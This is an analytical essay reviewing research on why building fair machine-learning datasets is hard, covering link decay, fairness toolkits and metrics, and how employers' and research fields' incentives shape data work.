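P8, an academic who built a dataset of images and text, stored the images' web addresses instead of copies. Zhao and colleagues mention this decision in several places but don't trace it through the levels. P8's own remarks cover the law, upkeep and credit. The rest of this account draws on other participants and other studies, so it is a reconstruction and not P8's full story.

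The decision whether to publish images or only their URLs starts with regulation. Copying someone's picture into a public dataset may infringe copyright, and publishing its URL seems safer. P8 had no experience with such rules, described "a big learning curve", and consulted an intellectual property lawyer.

Whether a curator can do that depends on the organisation. Many research groups can't pay for legal advice. In companies, the lawyers may make the decision themselves. Some of the creators Orr and Crawford interviewed said they were not allowed to publish images and had to publish links instead. The employer also decides whether anyone will look after the dataset later, and P1 said no university or company wants to spend millions every year on maintenance.

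Without maintenance, the links decay. By September 2022, Girrbach and colleagues could retrieve 90.7% of LAION-400M, which had come out the year before. *You Cannot Photograph the Same Street Twice* (2026) reports much greater losses from CityPulse, a dataset for studying urban change that refers to Google Street View images by identifier. Of 8,846 identifiers published in January 2024, only 4,526 still worked in August 2026. The losses may not be random. For a large web-scraped dataset, *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) found that images that failed to download contained slightly more faces on average than those that succeeded, though this doesn't show whose faces were lost.

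P8 talked about writing scripts to check the links periodically and finding equally diverse replacements. The norms of the discipline matter here because a researcher who spends a month repairing an old dataset usually has no new paper to show for it. *Autonomous Driving Research Requires a Community-Driven Data Paradigm* (2026) describes the result in its own field, where the original creators are expected to do all the maintenance even though students graduate, researchers change topics and grants end.

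Someone also has to judge what counts as an equivalent picture. If a photograph of a wedding in Lagos disappears, the replacement could be another wedding, another picture from Lagos or another picture of people of the same age. The choice depends on what that person thinks the original was there to represent.

Social and political conditions affect where replacement images can come from. P8 observed that a single institution often gathers data from marginalised regions and takes the credit, which gives people in poorer countries less reason to contribute. The images that were hardest to find the first time may therefore be the hardest to replace, so P8's decision to avoid a copyright problem can make the dataset less representative.

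Teams can avoid broken links, but each method has a drawback. *Public Domain 12M* (2024) stores its own copies of the images, which its maintainers can do because they understand all of them to be in the public domain, and it draws replacements from about 25 million others. A dataset built this way can include only public domain images. For the face dataset, a team could recruit volunteers who agree to let it store their photographs, but it would then face P12's recruitment costs.

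### Why participants knew little of the guidance

Zhao and colleagues found that participants had limited awareness of existing guidance on building fair datasets. P29 couldn't remember coming across any explicit guidelines. This limited awareness is striking because the participants had all tried to build such a dataset and should have had more reason than most to look for guidance.

Zhao and colleagues' explanation is that much of the guidance appears outside the main machine learning venues. The four works they cite as examples, including those by Hutchinson and colleagues and by Jo and Gebru, all came out at the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability and Transparency. A researcher who reads mainly computer vision papers could easily miss them. Zhao and colleagues presented their own study at NeurIPS, where such researchers were more likely to see it.

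This explanation is plausible but incomplete. Bender and Friedman published their template in a leading journal of computational linguistics, and more than half of the participants had worked with language data. *Datasheets for Datasets* appeared in a magazine for computer scientists in all fields. Some participants may have known about datasheets without thinking of them as guidelines for collecting fair data. The published list of interview questions covers which best practices people had used and what more general guidelines should contain, but includes no question about a particular piece of guidance. Participants might have answered differently if asked directly about datasheets.

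The thin answers that Heger and colleagues received suggest that better publicity would not be enough either. Knowing that annotators' pay should be reported does not help someone find out what a vendor paid.

### What the researchers recommend

Zhao and colleagues want conferences, funders, employers and lawmakers to make most of the changes. For composition, they recommend flexible categories, so that a dataset can include both how people describe themselves and how others label them, and later users can choose between the two. They also want more exchange between research communities. For process, they call for accessible legal resources and laws that protect data workers. For release, they ask funders to pay for maintenance and suggest treating long-term maintenance plans as research contributions.

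They propose a norm of paying at least the local minimum wage. This is weaker than some of their participants wanted (P29 hoped to pay "not just the minimum wages") and weaker than the standard set by Andrews and colleagues, who include several of the same people.

An appendix gives a much longer list of suggestions. Conferences could review datasets for legal risk, as some already review papers for ethical problems, so that each curator wouldn't have to find a lawyer. They could also create tracks for datasets from outside the West and help their makers travel. Outside organisations could watch for companies that advertise fairness without practising it. Curators could register their plans publicly before collecting anything, then report both the dataset they wanted and the one they managed to build. This last suggestion would take little effort, and it would give researchers a record they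 now lack of the compromises made in building a dataset.

For annotation, the appendix suggests keeping every annotator's label instead of only the majority's, and asking annotators to explain their choices. For broken links, it suggests keeping some of the collected data in reserve as replacements. Curators could also require users to register before downloading, which would help trace reuse but make the data slightly less open.

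Although the researchers want to avoid placing the burden on individuals, most of the appendix's advice on particular phases is addressed to curators. Some of it assumes bargaining power that participants said they lacked, such as the advice to negotiate a contract that lets curators see workers' identities and pay. A large company may get such a clause, but a graduate student buying a few thousand labels probably won't. The proposal for a whole field to rate vendors on transparency is more promising, because it doesn't depend on any one customer's bargaining power. Keeping spare images is also a good idea for common categories, but a team that could barely find enough pictures from a region has none to hold back. Sony AI's summary of the study, *Exploring the Challenges of Fair Dataset Curation* (2024), describes the recommendations as practical, but the study didn't test any of them.

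### How much weight the interviews can bear

The participants had all chosen to work on fairness, so their accounts are good evidence of what stops people who want to make datasets fair. If someone offers $100 an hour and still can't find annotators, more enthusiasm won't help. The interviews are much weaker evidence about people who don't care about fairness or have never considered it. P25 never heard colleagues talk about whether a dataset had to be fair, but that evidence is second-hand.

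Orr and Crawford provide a partial comparison, since they didn't choose dataset creators for an interest in fairness. Their participants described many of the same shortages of money, time and staff, but some had given fairness a low priority. Jitsev, of the image collection LAION-5B, said that the team was "less worried about the bias amplification" because it was trying to reproduce earlier results. A grant for annotators or a better template might not have changed that, because the team had a different goal.

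Participants in the study by Zhao and colleagues also had to have finished a dataset, so the obstacles in the paper are ones that people got past, even if they had to settle for less. Obstacles that usually end a project, such as being refused all funding, would be under-represented because the people they stopped did not qualify.

Like other interview studies, this one can't show which obstacles are most common. The interviewers followed up on different topics with different people, so how many people mentioned an obstacle depends partly on which topics came up.

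Participants were also explaining why their own work fell short, and people may find it easier to blame a vendor or a reviewer than a decision they regret. The researchers did not check the accounts against contracts, budgets or the datasets. Many of the accounts are detailed enough to be believable, and other groups report some of the same obstacles. In *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (2025), practitioners described unbalanced datasets, restricted access to data, unclear definitions of fairness and too little time. But only four of the 30 participants came from industry, so the interviews can't establish what these problems look like inside companies, where far more of the data is private.

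Researchers explain findings like these in four broad ways. One is that guidance and tools don't fit the work, as when a quality measure penalises the disagreement that a curator meant to record. Another is that employers and research fields reward other work, which would account for P21's remark that data is "a second-class citizen" in machine learning research. A vendor's secrecy about pay supports a third explanation, that no one role controls the dataset. P18's complaint that more diversity of one kind means less of another supports a fourth, that the demands of fairness conflict. Many authors combine several of these, and Zhao and colleagues draw on all four.

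## The view that guidance and toolkits do not fit the work

Practitioners and curators might do more for fairness if guidance and toolkits suited their work. This is the most hopeful of the four explanations, because rewriting a template or a piece of software is easier than changing what a company rewards. It also explains some of the trouble people have with existing guidance, such as datasheet questions that make no sense for continuously streaming data.

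Most of the direct evidence comes from companies and is about fairness toolkits, so it applies only indirectly to a doctoral student building a face dataset.

### What product teams asked for

For *Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems* (2019), Holstein, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues interviewed 35 people from 25 teams at ten large companies, working on products such as image captioning, web search, chatbots and automated essay scoring. In the main round of interviews, 29 people recalled times when they had found a fairness problem, then imagined returning to those moments with an oracle that could answer any question. This let them describe help that didn't exist yet. The researchers then surveyed 267 practitioners to find out how many had the same difficulties.

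At the time, most research on fair machine learning took the dataset as given and proposed algorithms to make the model less biased, but many interviewees said their teams looked to the training data first. The survey supports this, though respondents saw some questions only if their earlier answers made those questions relevant, so the percentages are based on different groups of respondents.

| Answer | Share of the 267 in the base | Share of the base giving this answer | Approximate number of people |
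|---|---|---|---|
| Our team considers fairness when collecting or curating data | 65% (teams with some control over this) | 58% | 100 |
| Our team has tried to fix a fairness problem by collecting more training data | 21% (teams that had tried to fix one) | 73% | 40 |
| Help with identifying the relevant groups would be very useful | 80% | 62% | 130 |
| Tools for designing test sets would be very useful | 70% | 66% | 125 |
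| Tools to help model developers and data collectors communicate would be very useful | 79% | 52% | 110 |
| Guidance during collection would be very useful | 25% | 60% | 40 |

More data was the most common remedy among teams that had tried one, but the 73% who reported it were only about 40 people. The figure also doesn't show whether the extra data solved the problem.

The interviews show why teams couldn't simply collect more data. An engineer working on essay scoring needed high-scoring essays by African American students, which were rare in the data. The team could find them only by paying someone to score every essay. A developer of an image captioner knew that the system misidentified major celebrities from some countries, but nobody on the team knew what those celebrities looked like, so they couldn't pick out the right pictures. The developer also never knew how many extra images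 would be enough, and had to wait two weeks for the result of each attempt.

These people already understood that representation matters. They needed a sampling method, local knowledge and an estimate of quantity, none of which a datasheet provides. The captioning team knew that some countries were missing, and the datasheet's questions on composition would only have helped them record it.

Most interviewees said that their teams had no process for collecting balanced data. One software engineer compared their team's habits to "the wild west", and a data scientist said their team used whatever data was available. These teams had no existing step where they could apply guidance on data collection.

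This evidence has two limitations. Holstein and colleagues recruited partly from teams whose products had been in the news for bias, and they acknowledge that their interviewees may have been unusually motivated. The survey also asked people whether tools that didn't exist would be useful, so it shows that practitioners felt they lacked help, but not that they would use it. For more than a dozen kinds of help, between 52% and 71% of those asked said "very" or "extremely" useful, which may partly be because they could approve of a tool without having to learn it.

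### What a fairness toolkit does

Researchers and companies have built many tools since then. The best known are fairness toolkits, such as IBM's AI Fairness 360 and Fairlearn, a Python library. A practitioner usually supplies a table with a row for each person. The columns include the model's decision, the person's group and, for some measurements, the correct answer. The software then calculates group fairness metrics, which compare the model's results between groups.

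A hypothetical bank has records of 1,100 loan applications, 1,000 from people in group A and 100 from people in group B. The bank trains a model on its past decisions, and the model reproduces them exactly. It approves 500 people in group A and 30 in group B.

A group's selection rate is the share of its members who are approved. The rate is 50% for group A and 30% for group B, a gap of 20 percentage points.

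The true positive rate counts only people who should have been approved. To calculate it, the bank needs to know who these people are, so suppose it hires annotators to read all the applications and mark each person as creditworthy or not. They mark 600 people in group A as creditworthy, of whom the model approved 450, and 36 in group B, of whom it approved 27. The true positive rate is 75% in both groups, so the gap is zero.

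The model therefore looks unfair on one metric and fair on the other. The bank can't use the software to decide which metric matters, because that depends on why the annotators marked fewer people in group B as creditworthy. If the annotators were right, the bank may want to ask why group B is poorer. If they misjudged 18 creditworthy people whom the model refused, then group B had 54 creditworthy applicants and the model approved half of them. The true gap would be 25 points, but the toolkit would still show a gap of zero.

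Toolkits also offer methods for reducing a gap. Some change the training data, some change how the model learns, and others change its decisions afterwards, for example by setting a different threshold for each group. Reweighing, which Kamiran and Calders described in 2012, changes the data by giving each record a weight. The weight is the number of records with the same group and approval outcome that the bank would expect if group and approval were unrelated, divided by the number it has.

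Overall, the bank approved 530 of 1,100 people, or 48.2%. If approval had nothing to do with group, it would have approved about 48.2 of the 100 people in group B. It approved 30, so each of those records gets a weight of 48.2 divided by 30, or about 1.61.

| Records | Observed | Expected | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, approved | 500 | 481.8 | 0.96 |
| Group A, refused | 500 | 518.2 | 1.04 |
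| Group B, approved | 30 | 48.2 | 1.61 |
| Group B, refused | 70 | 51.8 | 0.74 |

With these weights, both groups have an approval rate of 48.2%. Group membership on its own no longer predicts approval in the training data, so a model trained on that data is less likely to favour group A.

However, the 30 people approved in group B are the same people as before. If the bank approved six of them by mistake, those six mistakes now count as nearly ten. The bank has learned nothing about how these people came to apply, whether others in group B were put off from applying, or how anyone judged their applications.

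### Why the help comes too late for a curator

Curators make their hardest decisions before they have a table to put into the software. In the face dataset, giving extra weight to the few photographs of older women doesn't add any taken in dim light or make a test more reliable. In the bank example, approving one more creditworthy person would raise group B's true positive rate by nearly three points, but group A's by less than a fifth of a point. Group B's rate would become less sensitive to a single decision only if the dataset included more people from that group.

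Toolkits do even less for the other kinds of fairness that curators care about. Their metrics don't cover the consent of the people in the data or the pay of the annotators, so a dataset can show no gap on any metric even if its makers scraped every picture without asking. In *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits* (2022), Deng and colleagues watched practitioners use toolkits and found little support for the early stages of a project.

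Many teams also don't know each person's demographic group, which is the information a toolkit needs most. Companies that make products for American schools usually can't collect students' individual demographic data, according to Holstein and colleagues. A few teams tried to use data about whole regions or organisations, but soon gave up because they didn't have time to work out a method. A team working on automated hiring built a program to guess applicants' sex and ethnicity from their names and internet addresses, then decided not to use it because it was unreliable. Of the survey respondents who were asked, 70% said that tools for checking fairness without individual demographic data would be very useful.

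This objection is weaker for teams that build datasets in cycles, because they can train a model on a small first collection, use a toolkit to find out which groups it fails, and then collect more data from those groups. One of the image captioning teams in the study by Holstein and colleagues did something like the first part of this. Using a carefully designed test set, the team found that its system often described female doctors as nurses, and it traced the error to imbalances in the training data. But a team member recalled that they solved the problem by replacing both words with "healthcare professional". This was quick and probably spared many people an insulting caption, though it left the imbalance in the data. Measuring a model's failures can lead a team to improve its dataset, but the team may choose an easier fix if there is one.

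### What happened when people tried the toolkits

In *The Landscape and Gaps in Open Source Fairness Toolkits*, Lee and Singh (2021) used a focus group, interviews and a survey to compare six open-source toolkits with what practitioners wanted from them. Thirunahari's slides on the paper list the main complaints. The toolkits were hard to learn, gave little help with choosing a metric, covered only part of the model-building process and were difficult to connect to existing systems. Some displays gave people too much information, and others oversimplified the results. People also needed to explain the results to colleagues without technical training.

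Poor presentation of a toolkit's results matters because people act on those results. In *Towards Fairness in Practice*, Richardson and colleagues (2021) gave 20 practitioners a simulated scenario in which they used toolkits to make important decisions. The results strongly influenced what participants decided, even though the researchers found much to improve in how the toolkits presented them.

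Deng and colleagues held 11 think-aloud sessions with practitioners trying to use a toolkit, then collected 56 survey responses. Some practitioners deleted the column for sex, some changed the problem to suit the software, and some copied example code.

Deleting the sensitive attribute may not keep that information from a model, because other columns often carry it too. If most people in the bank's group B live in two districts, a model that uses the district can still treat them differently. Deleting the attribute also removes the column the bank needs to measure the gap.

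When a toolkit doesn't fit the problem, an engineer may change the problem to suit the toolkit, which is hard to notice because the software still runs. For example, a hospital might want to predict how many days of care each patient will need, while the toolkit's metrics compare yes-or-no decisions. If the engineer predicts "high need" or "low need" instead, a patient who needs 11 days and one who needs 60 may be counted as the same.

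Balayn, Yurrita and colleagues interviewed 30 practitioners in 2022 for *Fairness Toolkits, A Checkbox Culture?* (2023), the most detailed study of such behaviour. Twenty had already used Fairlearn or AI Fairness 360. They received a hospital dataset and explained how they would build a model to predict which patients would return within 30 days. The other ten, who had no practical experience with fairness metrics, did the same task, then had a tutorial on one of the toolkits and did a second task about patients' use of medical services.

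Balayn and colleagues planted problems in the data, which makes their study more relevant to curators than most studies of toolkits. According to their supplementary material, they made patients' region correlate closely with race in one dataset, so that deleting race would not remove the information about it. In the other, they deleted the recorded weight of some patients, mostly women, so anyone who dropped the incomplete records would drop many women before the toolkit measured anything. Even some of the most experienced participants relied on faulty rules of thumb, such as the belief that removing incomplete records always improves a model.

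The toolkits did help. Before the tutorial, the ten newcomers did not naturally think about fairness in the model's results. Afterwards they discussed gaps between groups, compared metrics and considered ways to reduce the gaps. One said the experience made them "realize that it's not only about the dataset". That is progress for an engineer, but it somewhat weakens the hope that toolkits will draw attention back to data.

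Many participants trusted the software too much. Six of the ten newcomers took the toolkits at face value, as did four of the nine with some experience of fairness and two of the 11 with the most. They ran every metric without considering what it meant, or called a model satisfactory once an arbitrarily chosen metric reached a certain value. Across all 30 participants, 11 said they would check all the available metrics. But running both metrics on the bank's model would produce a gap of 20 points on one and zero on the other, and the bank would still have to decide which to act on.

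Balayn and colleagues found no evidence that the toolkits made people either more or less likely to consider harms outside the metrics, such as poor working conditions for annotators or a system that nobody should build. More than half of the participants with more fairness experience worried that toolkits would narrow people's thinking to the metrics. The study supports the smaller claim that some people using a toolkit don't think critically about the metrics themselves.

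The improvement among newcomers is also hard to attribute to the software. They had a tutorial between the two tasks, a researcher questioned them about their reasoning while they worked, and no comparison group did both tasks without the tutorial. One participant credited a change of view more to the discussion than to the toolkit.

Some complaints were about ordinary software problems. One participant objected to how AI Fairness 360 required data to be arranged, and another found that it depended on old versions of other software. A third pointed out that an employer can't spare a new employee for a week or two just to learn a toolkit. *What Makes a Fairness Tool Project Sustainable in Open Source?* (2025) identified 50 fairness tool projects on GitHub and found that some were much better maintained than others. A practitioner who picks a neglected one may reasonably decide that fairness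 tools are unreliable.

### Whether better training would help more

Balayn and colleagues found that participants' ideas about harm did not differ notably between the two toolkits, but people using the same toolkit behaved very differently. This suggests that design did not cause most of the misuse, because if it had, people using the same toolkit should have made similar mistakes, and those mistakes should have changed with the toolkit. Design may still matter, since the study compared only two toolkits and both offer much the same metrics. But the results do suggest that swapping one existing toolkit for another would achieve little.

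How participants had learned about fairness seemed to matter more. Half of those who had learned about metrics mainly through code looked at every metric without considering what it meant, as did 70% of the newcomers. All ten who had learned through contact with researchers or colleagues from other disciplines judged their choices by how the model would be used. They might ask, for instance, whether it is worse to refuse care to someone who needs it or to offer it to someone who doesn't.

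People who seek out researchers may already be more critical, so these conversations may not have caused the difference. The groups are also very small. Still, the result makes sense, because choosing between a selection rate and a true positive rate requires an argument about how the decision affects people, and practitioners can learn to make such arguments by discussing them with others.

Courses did not always help. Four participants said they had taken machine learning ethics courses that introduced toolkits, but they did not reflect on any harms during the interview. A participant whose course had used case studies identified several. After hearing experts recommend putting data first, some participants failed to see that a model's design can also cause unfairness. Training can therefore fit the work as badly as software does, particularly when it teaches people which functions to call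 but not how to choose between them.

A survey of developers gives some support to both sides. For *From Expectation to Habit* (2024), Voria, Lambiase and colleagues recruited software practitioners through an online research platform, giving priority to those who knew about fairness toolkits, and received 181 responses to the main questionnaire. They used a standard model of why people adopt technology, which includes how useful people expect a tool to be, how easy it is to use, whether colleagues and employers support it, whether people enjoy it and whether they use it out of habit.

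Expected usefulness and habit were the main drivers in Voria and colleagues' survey. People intended to use a toolkit if they thought it would help them do their job, and habit was linked to both intention and reported use. Ease of use was not among the main drivers, which counts against the simplest argument about fit, that people avoid toolkits because they are awkward. A toolkit that is easy to use but doesn't solve a team's problem will probably stay unused. The finding about habit is less informative, since people who use a tool regularly are bound to report more of a habit. Voria and colleagues recommend building bias checks into routine development work, but their survey can't show whether this would create the habit or only reveal who already had it.

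I expect training to matter more for curators than another toolkit, but these studies mostly involved people who build models, so the claim needs evidence from people who build datasets.

When Holstein and colleagues' interviewees couldn't recognise celebrities from Taiwan, one colleague who knew the faces would have helped more than a toolkit or a course in metrics. In the survey, 67% of those asked said tools for sharing such knowledge between teams would be very useful.

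Sharing guidance between teams also has limits. Practitioners wanted guidance for their own type of product, but one interviewee who had compared experiences with other teams found that each problem had its own complications, even within the same field. The more closely guidance fits one team's work, the fewer other teams can use it. This may be why so much published guidance consists of general questions, which apply to almost any dataset but leave the curator to find the answers.

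### What a well-fitted tool would leave out

In *Seeing Like a Toolkit* (2022), Wong, Madaio and Merrill object to how toolkits present the work of AI ethics. They use the term "toolkit" for more than software that calculates metrics, and they find that toolkits lack guidance on labour, organisations and power. For example, a toolkit may include advice to consult the people a system affects, but nothing on how an engineer can get time for this or what to do when a manager refuses. They suggest improvements, but they are also wary of the toolkit as a form, because it can make a social problem look like a technical one.

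A better-designed toolkit could make this worse. Suppose the bank's toolkit ran automatically and showed a green light whenever the gap in true positive rates fell below five points. The bank's model would pass, even in the version of the example where the annotators misjudged 18 people. Staff who used to argue about the applications might stop because the check was complete. One participant in the study by Balayn and colleagues described fairness at many companies as "just a small checkbox".

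This risk is not yet a demonstrated effect, since Balayn and colleagues did not find that toolkits reduced attention to wider harms. Some participants had the opposite experience. One thought the large choice of metrics was valuable because it made people realise that fairness has no standard five-step solution. A toolkit designed to be quick would lose that benefit, so a tool that suits busy engineers may not make them think carefully about fairness.

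Poorly fitting tools also don't explain why some teams do nothing about fairness. In the survey by Holstein and colleagues, 36% of respondents said their team did not prioritise fairness at all, and only 21% said it did so a lot or a great deal. Teams in the first group might not use even a better tool. Participants in the later study said that whoever had requested a model usually had the final say on whether to use it, so a company could release a system even after an engineer had reported a gap.

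Tools can still give such an engineer evidence. Some of Holstein and colleagues' interviewees wanted metrics partly to persuade colleagues that a problem existed. A manager of a translation product said that a hundred examples of the same error would make it much easier to get people to accept the problem and solve it. Curators have less evidence to show, because a toolkit can measure the gap between two groups in the dataset but can't produce a number for people who never appeared in it or for annotators whose pay the vendor keeps secret.

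## The view that employers and research fields reward other work

Many researchers think fairness work fails because employers and research fields reward other work. An engineer who has found a gap between groups still needs time to collect better data and a manager who will delay a release for it. In their view, practitioners often know roughly what a fairer dataset would take, but companies promote people for shipping products, and research fields give jobs to people who build new models. They think a better template or toolkit wouldn't change these incentives.

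### Why data has low status in research

For *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work* (2021), Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues interviewed 53 practitioners in mid-2020. All worked on AI whose mistakes can hurt people or wildlife, such as systems for detecting cancer, approving loans or predicting where poachers will strike. More than half worked at startups.

The researchers, all at Google, studied what they call data cascades, which begin with a fault in the data that nobody deals with early on. The fault sets off other problems and surfaces later, often after people have started using the system. One team in India built a model to show wildlife patrols where to expect poachers. The patrollers disputed its predictions, and the team then learned that most poaching attacks were missing from the data. The patrols were already short of resources, so following the model could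 have left other areas open to poachers.

Of the 53 practitioners, 49 (92%) had experienced at least one data cascade, and 24 (45%) had experienced two or more in a single project. Some cascades took two or three years to appear. Sambasivan and colleagues judged that teams could have avoided most cascades by taking more care with the data earlier.

These practitioners knew that data quality mattered, and they cared about the people their systems affected. But employers and colleagues rarely notice an improvement to a dataset, while a new model can lead to a publication, citations and a job. Clients and funders were also reluctant to pay for careful collection and labelling, especially in India and Africa, and some clients expected "magic". Some teams responded by tuning a model until it did well in a demonstration, without improving the data.

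The researchers sorted the cascades by cause. The counts below are calculated from their percentages, and one person could report several causes.

| Cause of the cascade | India (23 people) | East and West Africa (14) | United States (16) | All (53) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable physical conditions, such as a camera that moves in the wind | 13 | 6 | 10 | 29 |
| Too little knowledge of the subject, such as medicine | 11 | 8 | 4 | 23 |
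| Conflicting rewards | 7 | 8 | 2 | 17 |
| Poor documentation between organisations | 4 | 5 | 2 | 11 |

Only 17 people reported a cascade caused by conflicting rewards, and only two of them were in the United States. These low counts are weaker evidence than they seem against the view that rewards explain the neglect of data, because the category includes conflicts with the partners who supply the data. For example, nurses at a clinic may gain nothing from recording extra details for an AI project. American practitioners mostly used existing sources, such as satellite images, so they probably depended less on such partners. Sambasivan and colleagues treat the low status of data work as a background condition that contributes to all the causes, and they give no figure for it. Their numbers are good evidence that data faults are common, but the link to careers rests on what practitioners said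 about their field.

The interviews also suggest that many practitioners don't know what to do. AI courses mostly use small, clean datasets and rarely teach students to plan a collection, train annotators or document the result. Someone who has never learned these skills might do the work badly even if it led to promotion. But universities choose what to teach, so the lack of training may be another result of the low status of data work.

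Most of the cascades had little to do with fairness. For example, a drop of oil on a medical image can look like cancer regardless of who the patient is. But if a field gives little credit for fixing faults that can make a whole system fail, it will probably give even less for finding forty more older women to photograph, because that barely changes the average score.

In *Do Datasets Have Politics?*, Scheuerman, Denton and Hanna (2021) analysed 114 papers that introduced computer vision datasets. They concluded that the datasets' makers valued efficiency over care, universality over context, impartiality over openness about their own perspective, and work on models over work on data.

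A team that shared these values would build its face dataset quickly from pictures on the web. It would present them as faces in general, say nothing about who chose the racial categories, and devote much of its paper to the model it trained. A team that asked every person for permission would have a smaller dataset and would have to use space in its paper to explain why.

Authors write papers to satisfy reviewers, so papers are good evidence of what a field rewards but weaker evidence of what authors care about. For example, some of the academic curators who spoke to Zhao and colleagues resented how little credit they got for datasets.

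### What companies ask of their staff

In 2020, Madaio and colleagues designed a fairness checklist with 48 practitioners. They found that a checklist could turn informal efforts into a regular process and strengthen the position of employees already arguing for fairness. But its success would depend on the company's culture, because a team under pressure can tick every box without changing its plans. The researchers didn't test whether teams that used the checklist built fairer systems, so the importance of organisational support is a well-informed but untested expectation.

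Rakova and colleagues interviewed 26 practitioners for a 2021 study of the company structures that help or hinder responsible AI work. *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* cites that study among several in which companies treated fairness as optional or dealt with it only when they had time. Wang, Datta and Dickerson asked 16 practitioners in 2024 what had led companies to make responsible AI a higher priority. They heard many motives, some of them conflicting, and found no step that was sure to work.

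Without a formal mandate, the work often falls to volunteers. For *Fairness Practices in Industry* (2025), Yan, Wang and colleagues interviewed 11 practitioners at seven large technology companies in 2022, all of whom worked on recommender systems, which choose the songs, posts or products that each person sees. The paper describes fairness efforts that individual engineers and researchers often started themselves, bringing in lawyers and other teams as they went. So some people will do the work without a reward, but the effort may end when they change jobs.

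Smith, Madaio and colleagues (2025), in *Pragmatic Fairness*, interviewed 21 experts on machine learning fairness from universities and companies. *Measuring the Immeasurable* (Smith, 2025), Smith's dissertation, gives a fuller account. In it, one expert said that everyone on a team may believe fairness is right and still put it off, because they have too much to do and some other task will get them promoted. Another described product teams that were interested but had no time that quarter, and asked the fairness staff to come back in three to six months. The expert thought this was reasonable. But if a team gives the same answer every quarter, the fairness work never gets done, even though the team hasn't rejected it.

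*Practitioner Insights*, a University of Calgary study, recruited 26 practitioners without mentioning fairness, which makes their answers a useful comparison. When asked how they weighed fairness against performance, usability and deadlines, 16 left it out of the decision, six treated it as negotiable and four considered it a core value. Sixteen also put product features ahead of fairness. One called fairness "a cherry on top of the cake". Another said that a team would give fairness a low priority unless it was an explicit product requirement.

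This is some of the clearest evidence that companies reward other work, but it has two weaknesses. Some participants worked on wireless communication, remote sensing or optical detection, where the data may include few people and there may be little reason to discuss fairness. Others didn't know what fairness meant. One thought a model was fair if its accuracy was above 80%, and another was hearing of the idea for the first time. Eleven relied on general performance measures instead of measuring fairness. At least some of these people therefore lacked the knowledge to act, not just a reason to.

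When asked what made fairness difficult, however, twelve of the same practitioners named problems with data and only one named lack of time. This may be because people who never schedule fairness work don't find out how long it takes. An interviewer who asks only about obstacles could therefore underestimate how much deadlines matter.

### When fairness is outside the job

People who work directly with data give similar answers. *Advancing Data Equity* (2025), by Cunningham, Shao and colleagues, draws on a late 2023 survey of 47 people in the United States who work on language datasets and a March 2024 focus group with five of them.

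Of the 47, 36 thought it important or very important that data teams develop systems that accurately represent users' experiences. Although 36 had collected or annotated data, only 11 had any experience of reducing bias in training data. People seem to value fairness more often than they get to work on it, as we would expect if employers and research fields reward other work.

When asked how they took account of social demographics and cultural differences, 17 respondents said that this did not apply to their role. Cunningham and colleagues describe the respondents' practices as neutral towards harm, but some of these answers may be accurate descriptions of the job rather than signs of indifference. As one respondent pointed out, some people receive data that someone else has already collected and can't change who is in it. If their answer is accurate, the employer made the important decision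 when it left fairness out of the role.

A language engineer in the focus group had spent about two years as an annotator, in a job where deadlines mattered more than label quality. The engineer also mentioned short contracts that "don't meet basic needs". An annotator on such a contract takes a risk by slowing down to question a category. A company can also have reasons not to look for bias, since finding it creates a cost and may damage the company's reputation.

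In the survey, 32 people said they judged annotators' work by quality, and only 15 by speed. However, quality usually meant following the guidelines consistently, and an annotator can consistently follow a guideline that suits only one dialect of English.

The sample is small. The researchers recruited partly through networks of people interested in fairness, which should have drawn respondents more concerned about demographics than usual, but more than a third still thought the subject was outside their job.

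### How business priorities weaken an audit

An audit checks a system or its data for harm, so it should reveal the groups a dataset has neglected. The experts Smith interviewed described compromises at every stage. Smith and colleagues call this satisficing, which means settling for a satisfactory result because you can't reach the ideal one.

Auditors first compromise on what to look for. Ideally they would consider everyone a system might harm, but this takes time, so many start with known problems. Some learn about these from complaints on social media or to customer service. Smith suggests that complaints could also help auditors win managers' support. But a company that relies on complaints learns of a harm only after it has happened, and only if the people affected complain loudly enough.

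Next, the auditor has to choose which groups to compare. One expert wanted to test every feature for all 12 to 15 characteristics on a list, but had to choose those that seemed most worth the money. Another said that auditors of a music service might compare large and small producers, or different genres, instead of races or genders. These comparisons matter to the business, and Smith notes that they can overlap with social inequality, since poorer musicians may have worse recording equipment. But a company could make small producers more visible without finding out how it treats women.

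Auditors also struggle to involve users. One expert said that asking people about an unreleased product was too risky for the company's public image, even if they signed a confidentiality agreement. Another pointed out that a team can't test a model on thousands of people around the world in the two weeks before release. Some teams therefore use invented accounts. An employee might set up an account for a nurse in Bangladesh, follow pages that a nurse there might follow, and see what the system recommends. This takes little effort and can reveal an obvious failure, but the account reflects the team's idea of a Bangladeshi nurse, which may be wrong in the same way as the team's data.

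Someone has to decide how much fairness is enough. Several experts described making a system as fair as they could without letting performance fall by more than a set amount. Suppose a company accepts a fall of up to 0.3% in the time people spend on its site. It can make a change that reduces that time by 0.2%, even if the change helps very few people, but not one that reduces it by 0.5%, however many people it would help. The limit makes some progress possible, but it sets a minimum only for performance, not for fairness.

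These compromises also affect what data companies collect. If auditors compare only three groups, the company has no immediate need for data on a fourth, and without that data the next audit can't include the fourth group either.

Research on other kinds of audit also supports this view. In 2023, Deng and colleagues studied practitioners who ask users to help find harmful behaviour in AI systems. These practitioners had trouble recruiting and rewarding suitable users and turning reports into something a team could act on, and they also met obstacles within their own organisations. Ojewale and colleagues interviewed 35 audit practitioners for a 2024 study of the tools available to them. Many tools help people set standards and evaluate systems, but they often do too little to help anyone hold a company to account, so a product team can still ignore an auditor's report.

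### The business argument for fairness

If companies reward profit, advocates can argue that fairness is profitable. One of Smith's experts called failing to serve a group of users "a market vulnerability", because those users may leave for a competitor. Others said that managers wouldn't support fairness work unless it helped the company's finances or at least didn't harm them. An expert who knew the criticisms of this approach replied that if the company fails, the fairness work ends too.

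Risk also gives managers a reason to pay for documentation and testing before anyone has complained. *Towards Integrating Fairness Transparently in Industrial Applications* (2020) recommends building checks into development partly because they make a fairness problem less likely to affect the business, and partly because regulation may come.

The argument works well when a neglected group is large or wealthy, but badly when it is small. For example, a company might sell a face recognition system to a million customers. The system fails to recognise 20% of the 10,000 customers in one small group and 2% of everyone else. If the company can afford only one project, it could photograph more people from the small group, which would cut their failure rate to 5%, or improve the system for everyone else, which would cut theirs to 1.5%.

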